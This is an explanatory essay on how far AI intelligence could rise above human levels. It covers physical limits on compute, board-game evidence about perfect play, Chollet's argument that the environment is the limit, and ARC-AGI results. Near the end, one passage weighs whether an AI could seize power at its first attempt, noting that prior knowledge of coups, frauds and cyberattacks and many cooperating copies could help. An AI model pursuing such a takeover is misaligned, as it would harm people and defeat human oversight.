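In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) tried to estimate AI's total room for improvement. They wrote the note, which they call rough, for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They measure progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as extra hardware.

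| Source of progress | Possible increase | Main reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^13 | People learn from far less computation than AI models, and human learning is itself far from ideal |
| Better chips | about 10^2 with current technology, 10^6 near the Landauer limit | Chips managed about 10^13 FLOP per joule, and the limit is about 3 × 10^19 |
| More chips | about 10^5 on Earth, and a further 10^9 in space | AI could use 100 times its share of electricity, and solar power could supply far more energy |

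Multiplying the three gives a factor of about 10^24 using energy captured on Earth, and about 10^33 using the Sun's entire output. Reversible computing could raise both.

The chip estimate is the most solid, because it compares a measured efficiency with a physical law. The software estimate is the largest single one for Earth and has the weakest support. Davidson and colleagues assume that a person's learning takes 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime, roughly Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP a second for 30 years. They projected that training GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP, which would make humans 10^5 times more efficient. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP a second, that advantage shrinks to 10^3. The rest of the software estimate, a factor of between 10^4 and 10^12, comes from judgements about how much better than a human a learner could be. Those judgements are based partly on the fact that people spend little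 of their lives in focused study and that evolution had to work within biological constraints.

Nobody knows whether engineers can get anywhere near these limits. Davidson and colleagues deliberately leave out regulation and other human constraints, and note that diminishing returns could slow progress long before physical limits do.

### Does more computation mean more intelligence?

Whether 10^24 times more computation would produce something incomprehensibly clever depends on the task and the method. Suppose a planner has ten options at every step and checks every possible sequence. Looking one step further ahead takes ten times the computation, so 10^24 times the computation lets it look only 24 steps further. Or suppose a system's error rate falls by 10% each time its computation grows tenfold. After 24 such increases, its error rate would be about 8% of what it was.

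A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no cleverer. Much of the extra tissue is needed to run a bigger body, which has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control. In an elephant, 97% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement.

Genewein and colleagues expect AI to pass the human level, but they also think the link between computation and intelligence is not straightforward. They write that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic task and that the big advances come from searching more efficiently. For example, a planner with ten options at each step can look 24 steps ahead by checking 10^24 sequences. If it can rule out eight of the ten options at each step, the same number of checks takes it about 80 steps ahead.

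In 2025 the neurosurgeon Jeffrey Arle argued that adding computing power brings smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. If so, a machine with vastly more computing power than a brain might be only moderately more intelligent. The evidence from brains supports this for any one design. But primates evolved neurons that stayed small as their brains grew, which gave them more intelligence for a given brain size, and better algorithms can give machines more intelligence for a given amount of computing power. Arle's argument therefore also has to assume that better designs will soon run out, and the evidence from brains can't establish that.

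Even if returns flatten, a small lead can decide a contest, as with the two taxis racing for one passenger. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this point against the view that the difficulty of large computing problems will keep AI weak. A machine can beat its rivals by solving only slightly larger problems than they can, or by finding good enough answers sooner.

### What human evolution can tell us

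Hominin brains tripled in size over three million years, and hominins went from making simple stone tools to building spacecraft. Hofman thinks the cortex grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits. If those added circuits made such large advances possible, adding more might make further large advances possible.

*Messing with the mind* points out that hominin bodies grew as well, so some of the increase in brain size may have come with a larger body. But body growth can't explain the whole increase. Across mammals, brain mass grows roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so tripling the brain through body growth alone would require a body more than four times as heavy, and hominin bodies grew by much less. According to Scientific American, the human brain is 7.5 times the size expected for a mammal of our weight.

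A more serious difficulty is that brain size and achievement have recently moved in opposite directions. According to *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities*, the average human brain shrank by about 10% over the last 10,000 years, the period in which people invented farming, writing and science. Most of that progress must have come from factors outside individual brains, such as larger populations and knowledge passed down the generations. The brain's earlier growth may have made this progress possible, but we can't infer from it how much another tripling in brain size would add.

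The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that we should think of ourselves as about the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation. Evolution is slow, and humans began building cities almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they had the brains for it. If a slightly less clever species could have built them, it would probably have done so earlier.

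The premise is plausible, although people with brains like ours lived for a couple of hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, so intelligence may not have been the only thing missing. But even if the premise is right, it shows only that humans are close to a threshold, not how far that threshold is from the ceiling. Similarly, knowing that a runner barely qualified for a race doesn't tell us whether the fastest possible time is 1% faster or 30% faster.

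The argument undermines one reason for thinking that humans are near the ceiling of intelligence. Natural selection had millions of years to improve how our ancestors walked and saw, but almost none to improve their algebra, so it would be surprising if it had already produced the best possible mathematician. There is very likely room to improve on human ability in such subjects, though the argument doesn't establish how much.

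### Are human minds already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks the comparison with apes is misleading because humans have passed a threshold and there is no higher one. A simple computer can run any program that a supercomputer can, given enough time and memory. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are universal in a similar way and can, in principle, understand anything that can be understood. An AI could have more speed and memory, but people can add to their own with paper and computers, so in his view there would be no ideas that an AI could grasp and people never could.

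Given unlimited time and paper, a person could carry out by hand every step of any program, including a superintelligent one. But at one step a second, the person would need about 32 million years to do what a computer running at 10^15 operations a second does in one second. The person also wouldn't need to understand the result, just as someone can do long division by rote without understanding why the method works.

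On Deutsch's view, whether humans have any headroom therefore depends on whether there is a deadline. Given unlimited time, a person and a machine might eventually solve the same problems, but under a deadline, speed and memory determine who solves them. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If a transistor circuit needed a thousand steps in a row to do the work of one neural signal, it could still run 10,000 times faster than a brain. At that speed, a century of thought would take less than four days. This compares only how fast signals could follow one another, and nobody yet knows how to build a circuit that does everything a neuron does in a thousand steps.

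Memory may matter as much as speed. Someone who can hold only a few ideas in mind can write the others down, but has to keep looking back at the notes and may never notice that a fact on page 3 bears on a problem on page 9,000. Better tools would help, but if a tool finds the connection itself, the tool is doing the thinking. Genewein and colleagues point out that humans could in theory match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the work, so their definition limits the human experts to 2010 technology.

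Deutsch's argument also assumes that understanding is all or nothing. An ant's brain might be able to run any program if someone attached enough memory to it, but the ant still couldn't do physics, because it has the wrong program. Deutsch accepts this, and holds that humans have a program that can create new explanations without limit. Even if that is true, another program could find the same explanations with a thousandth of the effort.

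## Board games: how far above human play perfect play lies

We can sometimes use board games to measure how much better a cleverer mind would perform, which we can't do with estimates of computing power. If a game has no dice or hidden cards and can't go on for ever, every position is either a win for one side or a draw when both sides play without mistakes from then on. Perfect play means never making a move that worsens this result for the player making it, and computers can work out perfect play for some games.

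In noughts and crosses, perfect play leads to a draw, and most adults can play perfectly every time with a little practice, so even a superintelligence would only draw against them. Draughts, chess and Go leave progressively more room to improve on human play.

### How researchers solved draughts

Checkers, or draughts, has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak.

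The team worked from both ends of the game. One program worked backwards, finding the result of every position with one piece, then every position with two, and so on. Each line of play led either to a position it had already solved or to a repetition, which is a draw. By 2005 it had solved all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Other programs searched forwards from the opening until the lines they needed reached these solved positions.

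The forward search could skip most positions. To prove that Black can avoid losing, a program needs to find only one good reply to each White move. With eight legal moves at each turn, there are about a billion sequences of ten moves (8^10), but in the best case a proof needs only about 33,000 of them (8^5).

The resulting program never loses from the starting position, but researchers haven't computed the result of every position that could arise. They have done so for Awari, a smaller game. For Hex on large boards, they know that the first player can force a win but not how.

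Marion Tinsley, the best human draughts player, came close to perfect play. He lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, and in 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the Schaeffer team's program. But a record against human opponents can include mistakes that nobody exploited. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* describes a position that masters considered a certain win for White for 97 years, until Chinook proved them wrong in less than a second.

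Experts have misjudged programs in the same way. Two leading Awari programs had a reputation for almost perfect play, but when researchers solved the game, they found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time (Husna and Müller, 2025, *Analysing KataGo*).

### Mistakes in chess endgames

Chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in draughts, and nobody has solved it. The backwards method still works when few pieces remain, and it produces endgame tablebases, which list the result of every position up to a certain number of pieces. A free one now covers positions with up to seven of the 32 pieces that start a game, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

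Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a six-piece tablebase to count human blunders, meaning moves that turn a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They examined 24.6 million positions from online amateur games and 880,000 from international tournaments. The share of legal moves that were blunders, β, predicted mistakes better than the player's skill did. The blunder rate roughly followed the formula

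β / (*c* − (*c* − 1)β)

where *c* is how many times likelier a player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. The best fit for *c* was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. If nine legal moves in ten are blunders, someone moving at random errs 90% of the time, an amateur about 38% and a tournament player about 8%. So even very strong players have some headroom with only six pieces on the board.

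Chess engines make mistakes here too. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested two leading engines on positions with three to five pieces. When the engines used only their neural networks, without looking ahead, they chose a wrong move in 1% to 2% of positions. Searching up to 400 positions before each move greatly reduced the errors in the endgames where the team tried it. We can't compare these rates directly with the human ones, because the engines were not at full strength and the team generated its positions artificially.

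### Ratings near the ceiling

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict the average score per game, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)), according to the formula in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026). A lead of 200 points gives about 0.76.

Magnus Carlsen leads the human rating list for December 2026 with 2,804 points, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). His peak was 2,882. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) puts Stockfish at about 3,600. A gap of 800 points gives the engine an expected score of 0.99 per game, so Carlsen would get about one point from 100 games, such as two draws and 98 losses. This is only a rough guide because engines and humans earn their ratings in separate pools of players, as *Do programming languages still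 matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) points out.

Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw. If they are right, Carlsen would make at least one losing mistake in each of those 98 games. The best humans are therefore much further from the ceiling in chess than Tinsley was in draughts.

Nobody has measured how far Stockfish is from perfect play. University of Alberta researchers, who test engines against exact solutions, said in a 2024 presentation that this gap generally can't be estimated for chess or Go because the openings and middle games are too complicated. It can be measured for Hex on boards of up to 9 × 9, where a program can play perfectly. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) sets perfect play on these boards at zero on the Elo scale and measures how far below it other programs fall.

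A perfect chess player's rating might not be far above those of strong engines. Suppose an engine plays it 100 times, draws 98 games and loses two. The engine scores 49 points to 51, a gap of 400 × log₁₀(51/49), or about 7 Elo points. If the engine halved its losses, it would gain only 3 or 4 points. Draws compress the scale near the top, so a small gain in rating can reflect a large reduction in mistakes.

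A perfect player could even have a lower rating than Stockfish. In a drawn position, every move that keeps the draw counts as perfect, including moves that make the game easy for a weak opponent. A player who sets traps would win more often. The ceiling on results against fallible opponents therefore depends on the mistakes they tend to make, and perfect play may not reach it.

### AlphaGo Zero and the limits of human knowledge

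Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, and people have studied it for thousands of years. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from expert games, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1. One of its moves, now known as Move 37, went against centuries of conventional wisdom, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

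DeepMind then built a version, AlphaGo Zero, that learned without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it started with random moves and improved by playing against itself. Its single neural network estimated which moves in a position were promising and who would win. Before each move in training, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. After each game, the program adjusted the network so that its estimates more closely matched the search's choices and the actual winner. The improved network made the next searches better, and the cycle repeated.

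After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master, a similar program that had started from human games, had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

We can use the 89–11 score to estimate how far Master was from perfect play. Tournament Go adds a half-point to one side's score to prevent draws, so one colour can always force a win. If each program had that colour in 50 games, a perfect player in Master's place would have won at least 50. Master won 11, so it must have lost at least 39 games from a winning position. The professionals it had beaten were even further from perfect play.

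Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals hadn't known. The paper suggests that human data may impose a ceiling on systems that learn from it, although some chess models trained on the games of weak human players have outplayed those players.

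In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero as further evidence that the best humans don't mark the limit of intelligence. He writes that no person could reinvent Go strategy alone and then beat the masters, but the program did so in three days. The argument is convincing for skill at Go, but it doesn't show that humans learn inefficiently. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero needed millions. By Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, a human professional may still be the more intelligent Go player.

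Today's Go programs also fall short of perfect play. Husna and Müller gave KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, endgames that it could win with perfect play, and had it play them against an exact solver. It won 90.8% of games in one set of positions. They also cite research in which programs trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses beat it more than 97% of the time, even when it used some search.

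Self-play does not always lead to perfect play, even in much simpler games. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular grid, and the one forced to eat the poisoned corner loses. The Connect Four program matched an exact solver on 78.5% of moves and made at least one mistake in each of 60 test games, though the solver counted a needlessly slow win as a mistake. The Chomp program played perfectly on square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins, but not on a 10 × 11 board. When the researchers added the solver's answers to its training, it played all 60 games on that board perfectly. This shows that the network could represent perfect play there, but self-play alone had not produced it.

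### Can many minds replace a better one?

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against thousands of people. Led by four chess masters, they discussed the position in an online forum and voted on each move. Kasparov won. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds don't combine efficiently, probably because speech carries so little information between brains.

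One game is weak evidence, and voting is a crude way to combine opinions. If each voter independently has a 60% chance of finding the best move, a majority of a thousand voters will almost certainly choose it. If only 5% find it and the rest choose the same plausible but wrong move, adding voters doesn't help. Discussion can help if the 5% convince the others, which is easier in chess than in most subjects because anyone can play through the moves and check.

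AlphaGo Zero provides a better measurement of how much extra thought of the same quality can add. Its rating was 3,055 when it played its network's first choice and 5,185 when it used the same network to guide a search. Combining many quick judgements in the right way therefore added more than 2,000 points.

But the gain has limits. On the hardest endgame puzzles, KataGo's success rate rose at first as Husna and Müller allowed it more search, then began to fall. In one puzzle with a single winning move, it ended up spending almost all its search on a losing move. A million copies of a program may all misjudge the same positions, in which case a program with better judgement could beat them all.

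### Beyond board games

AlphaGo Zero started with no human games, but it had a perfect description of the rules, so every position it considered could really occur, however far ahead it looked. Someone planning a city's taxi routes has only an approximate model of the traffic. A powerful search through that model may find a plan that works well in the model because of an error in it, but fails on the road.

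Go games are also quick to simulate. If each of AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games had been a real-world trial lasting a day, with 1,000 trials running at once, training would have taken more than 13 years instead of three days. Go also has a clear winner, so the program could learn from the result of every game. Nobody can score a foreign policy or a novel so quickly, and people may never agree on the score.

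Success in one game doesn't amount to general intelligence either. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design can master chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, but only with a separate network trained for each game. Yudkowsky replies that human civilisation also had no outside teacher and learned by a kind of self-play, and asks why an AI couldn't surpass human reasoning in the same way. But people could test their ideas on the physical world, for example by seeing whether a bridge stood, and an AI would need some comparable test. Genewein and colleagues suggest that systems could generate new training data by acting in simulations and in the real world, but real-world trials would bring back the delays that AlphaGo Zero avoided.

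These obstacles make it harder for a machine to improve by self-play, but humans are not necessarily closer to the ceiling outside games, because people also learn slowly when feedback is late or ambiguous. Draughts masters had fixed rules, clear results and plenty of practice, and they still misjudged a position for 97 years. In fields where mistakes are harder to detect, human experts may be even further below the ceiling.

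## François Chollet's argument that the environment is the limit, and his ARC tests

A Go program needs nothing from the outside world except the rules and a computer to run on. François Chollet thinks that outside games, minds depend so heavily on their surroundings that the surroundings decide how intelligent they can become. He made the case in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, and Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI quotes and answers it almost point by point. The argument runs roughly as follows:

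1. Every intelligence is specialised. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
2. A brain needs a suitable body and culture, both to develop and to work.
3. People with exceptional brains don't gain exceptional power, so something other than the brain must be holding people back.
4. Most human intelligence lies in civilisation, in its books, tools and accumulated methods.

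Chollet concludes that nobody can make a machine vastly more intelligent just by improving its brain, any more than a factory can produce more by speeding up one conveyor belt. In his view, mind, body and surroundings have to improve together, and he expects this to happen at a roughly steady pace. His point here is that a much better brain would largely go to waste, not that human brains are the best possible.

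### Octopuses and feral children

Chollet supports the first premise partly with the no-free-lunch theorem, which is a weak argument in a world as regular as ours. He also gives a more interesting example, a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubts that it would learn to use its limbs or survive more than a few days, because human brains have built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a moving head.

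Yudkowsky replies that there are two kinds of built-in expectations, and uses coin flips to illustrate them. One learner always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule but starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, so it also begins at 73%. If the coin actually lands heads 7% of the time, the first learner never improves. After 1,000 flips with 70 heads, the second is down to (72 + 70 + 1)/(98 + 1,000 + 2), or 13%, and after 10,000 flips it is below 8%. Without the misleading start, it would have reached 7.1% after the first 1,000. A wrong expectation of the second kind slows learning but doesn't limit what the learner can eventually know.

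Nobody knows which learner the brain's movement centres resemble more. Yudkowsky doubts this matters much, because people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. They could also train a machine-learning system to control the arms. He adds that human intelligence, unlike that of octopuses, is general enough to have put people on the Moon.

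Chollet cites feral children as evidence that a brain needs a culture. He says that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language or human behaviour when they return to society, though he admits the evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky compares this to eyesight. The brain's visual area doesn't develop properly without light in childhood, but that doesn't mean the light contains the instructions for seeing. Evolution could rely on light because it was always there. If a tenth of our ancestors had grown up in darkness, we would probably have evolved to manage without it. Children have always had adults around them too, so we can't tell from feral children how much of a person's intelligence comes from outside. Evolution's failure to find a solution also doesn't show that engineers can't, since engineers use wheels and steel and no animal has evolved either.

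Human brains do depend on other people. But a feral child is a poor model for an AI system trained on millions of books, which meets far more of human culture than any child does. Chollet also imagines an AI with a superhuman brain in a human body in the modern world, and expects it to do no better than a clever person. That conclusion depends largely on the human body, which would make the AI read with two eyes and type with ten fingers. Yudkowsky asks why a real system couldn't take in the whole internet, or think a million times faster than we do.

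Yudkowsky's point applies here too: needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to use an octopus's body, Chollet's premise would be true, but the delay would hardly matter.

### Do cleverer people get more done?

Chollet's third premise bears most directly on how much a better brain would achieve. Mind Matters (2018) repeats his essay's examples. The physicist Richard Feynman reported an IQ of 126, and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had an IQ of 124, while people with IQs in the 170s lead unremarkable lives.

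These examples are weaker than they look because very high IQs are so rare. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 60,000 times as many people score above 120 as above 170. If someone above 170 were a thousand times as likely to make a great discovery as someone between 120 and 170, the lower group would still make about 60 great discoveries for every one made by the higher group. Most people in the higher group might also discover nothing important.

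Yudkowsky answers that variation among humans doesn't limit the variation among possible minds, and he gives a genetic reason. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, and it can't have contained much new machinery. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the combination much. Complex abilities therefore spread only when almost everyone already has most of the parts, and people end up with the same basic design. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), Yudkowsky had argued that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot.

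This reply shows that "no mind could do it" doesn't follow from "no human has done it", but it leaves open what a mind far outside the human range would achieve. If the benefits of intelligence do level off among humans, they might continue to level off beyond the human range, or they might rise again in a mind with a different design.

There is also evidence against the idea that intelligence exists only relative to a situation. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* points out that people who are good at one intellectual task tend to be good at others. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, so either score accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52). People seem to differ in some general ability, although abilities that are correlated in humans needn't be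 correlated in machines.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely gives anyone great influence, and mentions William James Sidis, a child prodigy whose life turned out sadly. But he thinks a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were large and fast enough. He also rejects Chollet's claim that science advances at a steady pace. He thinks it accelerates because each advance provides tools for the next, as when quantum physics helped people build better computers.

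### How much of our intelligence is outside our heads?

Chollet asks us to imagine a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, who would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Most of what that person lacked, compared with a gifted person today, was outside the brain. This is a convincing account of what limits a person within one lifetime.

The argument is less convincing as an account of what limits minds in general. The metals, the planets and the laws of physics were the same 10,000 years ago, but people have since added writing, mathematics and laboratories. Culture limits each generation, but each generation can raise the limit for the next. Yudkowsky asks why a more powerful intelligence couldn't go through the same sequence much faster. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) makes a similar argument. It accepts that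 mind, senses and surroundings have to develop together, but calls this "a recipe, not a restriction", because developers are already giving AI systems internet access, robots and automated laboratories.

The disagreement is partly about a number. Chollet writes that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. If a share *s* of the work can't be sped up, the overall speed-up is

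1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/1,000)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. A 50-fold speed-up requires *s* to be about 2%. If *s* is 50%, faster thinking at most doubles the pace, and Chollet's claim implies an even higher share. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky measured *s*. The share also needn't stay fixed, because Yudkowsky expects that researchers who think quickly would redesign their work to need fewer and smaller experiments.

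### Does data limit every learner?

*Limits to Learning*, an essay that draws on *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, makes Chollet's point about culture in more detail. It argues that people owe nearly all their distinctive abilities to copying what earlier generations found out by trial and error. Hardly anyone would invent counting to a hundred alone, natural as it feels, and Europeans used Roman numerals for over a thousand years without coming up with a better system. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they didn't know how the Inuit hunted, dressed and built shelters. The essay describes the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees as "small to none". It argues that humans differ in having an inborn drive to imitate, which lets knowledge build up.

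The essay applies the same idea to machines through scaling laws, which describe how a neural network's errors depend on its size and the amount of data it learns from. It treats size as a measure of thinking and data as a measure of observation. With a fixed amount of data, making the network bigger reduces its errors only up to a point. AlphaGo Zero avoided this limit because it could generate as many games as it needed, but nobody can generate reliable data about the physical world that way. The essay presents a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having immediate access to every research paper of the next fifty years.

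Most researchers would probably take the papers. But that choice compares one person's intelligence with fifty years of work by millions of people, who had to think to write the papers. Chollet also credits Einstein's discoveries to the ideas that were in circulation, including Maxwell's equations and the necessary geometry. Einstein needed those ideas, but other physicists had them too and didn't find general relativity.

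The comparison with chimpanzees may even count against Chollet. A drive to imitate is a feature of the brain, so if adding one to an ape was enough to eventually produce a species that builds rockets, a change in a brain's design can have enormous effects.

*Limits to Learning* is more convincing when it claims that every learner needs data, which is also true of AIXI. It infers that an AI could not seize power at its first attempt, because it would have to fail conspicuously before it knew how. It says the astronauts and engineers behind the Moon landings succeeded only after exhaustive simulation and many failed rockets. This is a fair warning against treating intelligence as magic, but how much practice an unprecedented task needs depends on how many of its parts are already familiar. A system that has read about every past coup, fraud and cyberattack would start with relevant knowledge,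 and many copies could practise different parts and pool what they learn.

### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet gave his 2019 definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring skill, a mathematical form. For each task in a chosen range, he compares three quantities, all measured as shares of the information in a solution:

- *G*, the generalisation difficulty, is the part of the solution that the training examples leave the learner to work out.
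- *P*, the priors, is the part that was built in from the start.
- *E*, the experience, is the relevant information that the learner picked up along the way.

In simplified form, a system's intelligence on a task is *G*/(*P* + *E*), and its overall intelligence is a weighted average across the range of tasks. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task where *G* is 0.6. The first had 0.1 built in (*P*) and gained 0.2 from experience (*E*), so it scores 2. The second had 0.5 built in and gained 0.1 from experience, so it scores only 1, even though it needed less experience. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they are defined using Kolmogorov complexity.

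Chollet later went further than this definition, describing intelligence as a conversion ratio and comparing humans to a ball that is already nearly round. He did so in a post that Towell called recent when replying to it on 10 April, probably in 2026. According to Towell, Chollet also holds that machines' speed, memory and recall are separate advantages that people can mostly get from external tools.

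A guessing game shows why such a ratio has an optimum. Suppose a hidden rule is one of 1,024 equally likely candidates, and a player can ask yes-or-no questions to find it. Each answer can at best halve the candidates left, so even a perfect player needs ten questions. A player who needs 15 can improve by a factor of at most 1.5, however intelligent they become.

With about a million candidates, a perfect player needs only 20 questions, but a person who can't keep track of a million possibilities might choose questions badly and need hundreds. So a player who is nearly perfect on the small version may not be on the large one. Towell raises essentially this objection, arguing that human intelligence can be near the optimum on the kinds of problems evolution tested and far from it on others. Chollet's own definition measures efficiency only over a chosen range of tasks, so the claim that humans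 are near the optimum should also be limited to such a range.

Towell's second objection is that people can't outsource working memory, the handful of items they can consider at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can compare only about seven at a time. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose seven items from 500, so checking one combination a second would take 47 million years. Some patterns don't appear in any group of seven. For example, if a lamp is on only when an even number of 500 switches are up, the positions of any seven switches reveal nothing about the lamp.

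Towell goes too far in concluding that such patterns are invisible to people even with perfect external storage. Anyone who suspects the rule about the switches can check it in a few minutes by going down the list with a pencil and keeping count. The hard part is thinking of the rule. Paper helps people test an idea that involves many variables much more than it helps them come up with one, so Chollet seems wrong to treat working memory as mostly replaceable by tools.

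### What the ARC tests involve

Chollet designed the first ARC test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure efficient learning directly. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help much. In a post that Simon Willison quotes, Chollet calls the test the simplest possible assessment of the ability to adapt. He never meant a pass to show that a machine had caught up with people. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type.

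ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of games. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 135, each played on a 64 × 64 grid, and the organisers keep 110 private. Players get no instructions. They have to work out what their actions do and what counts as winning, and then win, over a series of levels that combine the same rules in harder ways.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an AI that completes a level in *a* actions scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%, where *h* is the human baseline. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. *VISTA* (2026) describes the baseline as roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. The organisers wrote in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI systems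 learn.

### Results from 2025 to 2026

The winning system in the 2025 competition scored 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2. In 2026 the winner scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). These systems ran offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard with an open model and four graphics cards. Several copies of the model wrote and tested small programs for transforming the grids, and another step checked and revised their answers.

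Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. When the test appeared, every leading model scored below 1%, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists ways models were still failing that spring. The models identified what an action did but not the general rule, mistook a game for one from training, or completed a level without learning anything useful for the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra was writing down each game's rules in its own compact shorthand and using them to plan.

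The scores depend heavily on the test setup. In the standard setup, a model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. An adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets too long.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | roughly triple in OpenAI's test |
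| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The July standard score comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the adapted result from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI argues there that agents do best when they remember what they have done. Letting them remember seems reasonable for a comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move. The standard setup is more useful for comparing companies' models with one another, because it tests them all the same way.

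Better memory alone raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points on a measure that the organisers treat as learning efficiency. This makes it hard to treat memory and the conversion ratio as separate in Chollet's theory.

### What the scores show about the optimum

Towell cited the gap between people and machines on ARC as evidence for Chollet's view that humans learn almost optimally. That gap has closed on these tests, at least with the adapted setup. It is harder to say whether the new results show that humans are far from the optimum.

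ARC percentages can't show how far an AI exceeds the human baseline. An AI reaches the maximum of 115% on a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, so an AI twice as efficient as the baseline and one a hundred times as efficient would get the same score.

The action counts are more informative. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra, in the adapted setup, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. If scores had no maximum, a level finished in 48.3% of the baseline actions would score about 430%. On typical levels, the median player therefore seems to use at least twice as many actions as necessary.

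The difference in learning could be larger than that, because the counts include the moves needed to carry out a solution. Suppose the shortest route through a level takes 20 moves, a person takes 50 and a machine takes 24. The machine has used about half as many moves in total, but only 4 of them for exploring, compared with the person's 30. However, people may explore carelessly when wrong moves carry no penalty. The comparison is also with the median player. The best human players might match the machine, in which case these games would not show that it is possible to do better than them.

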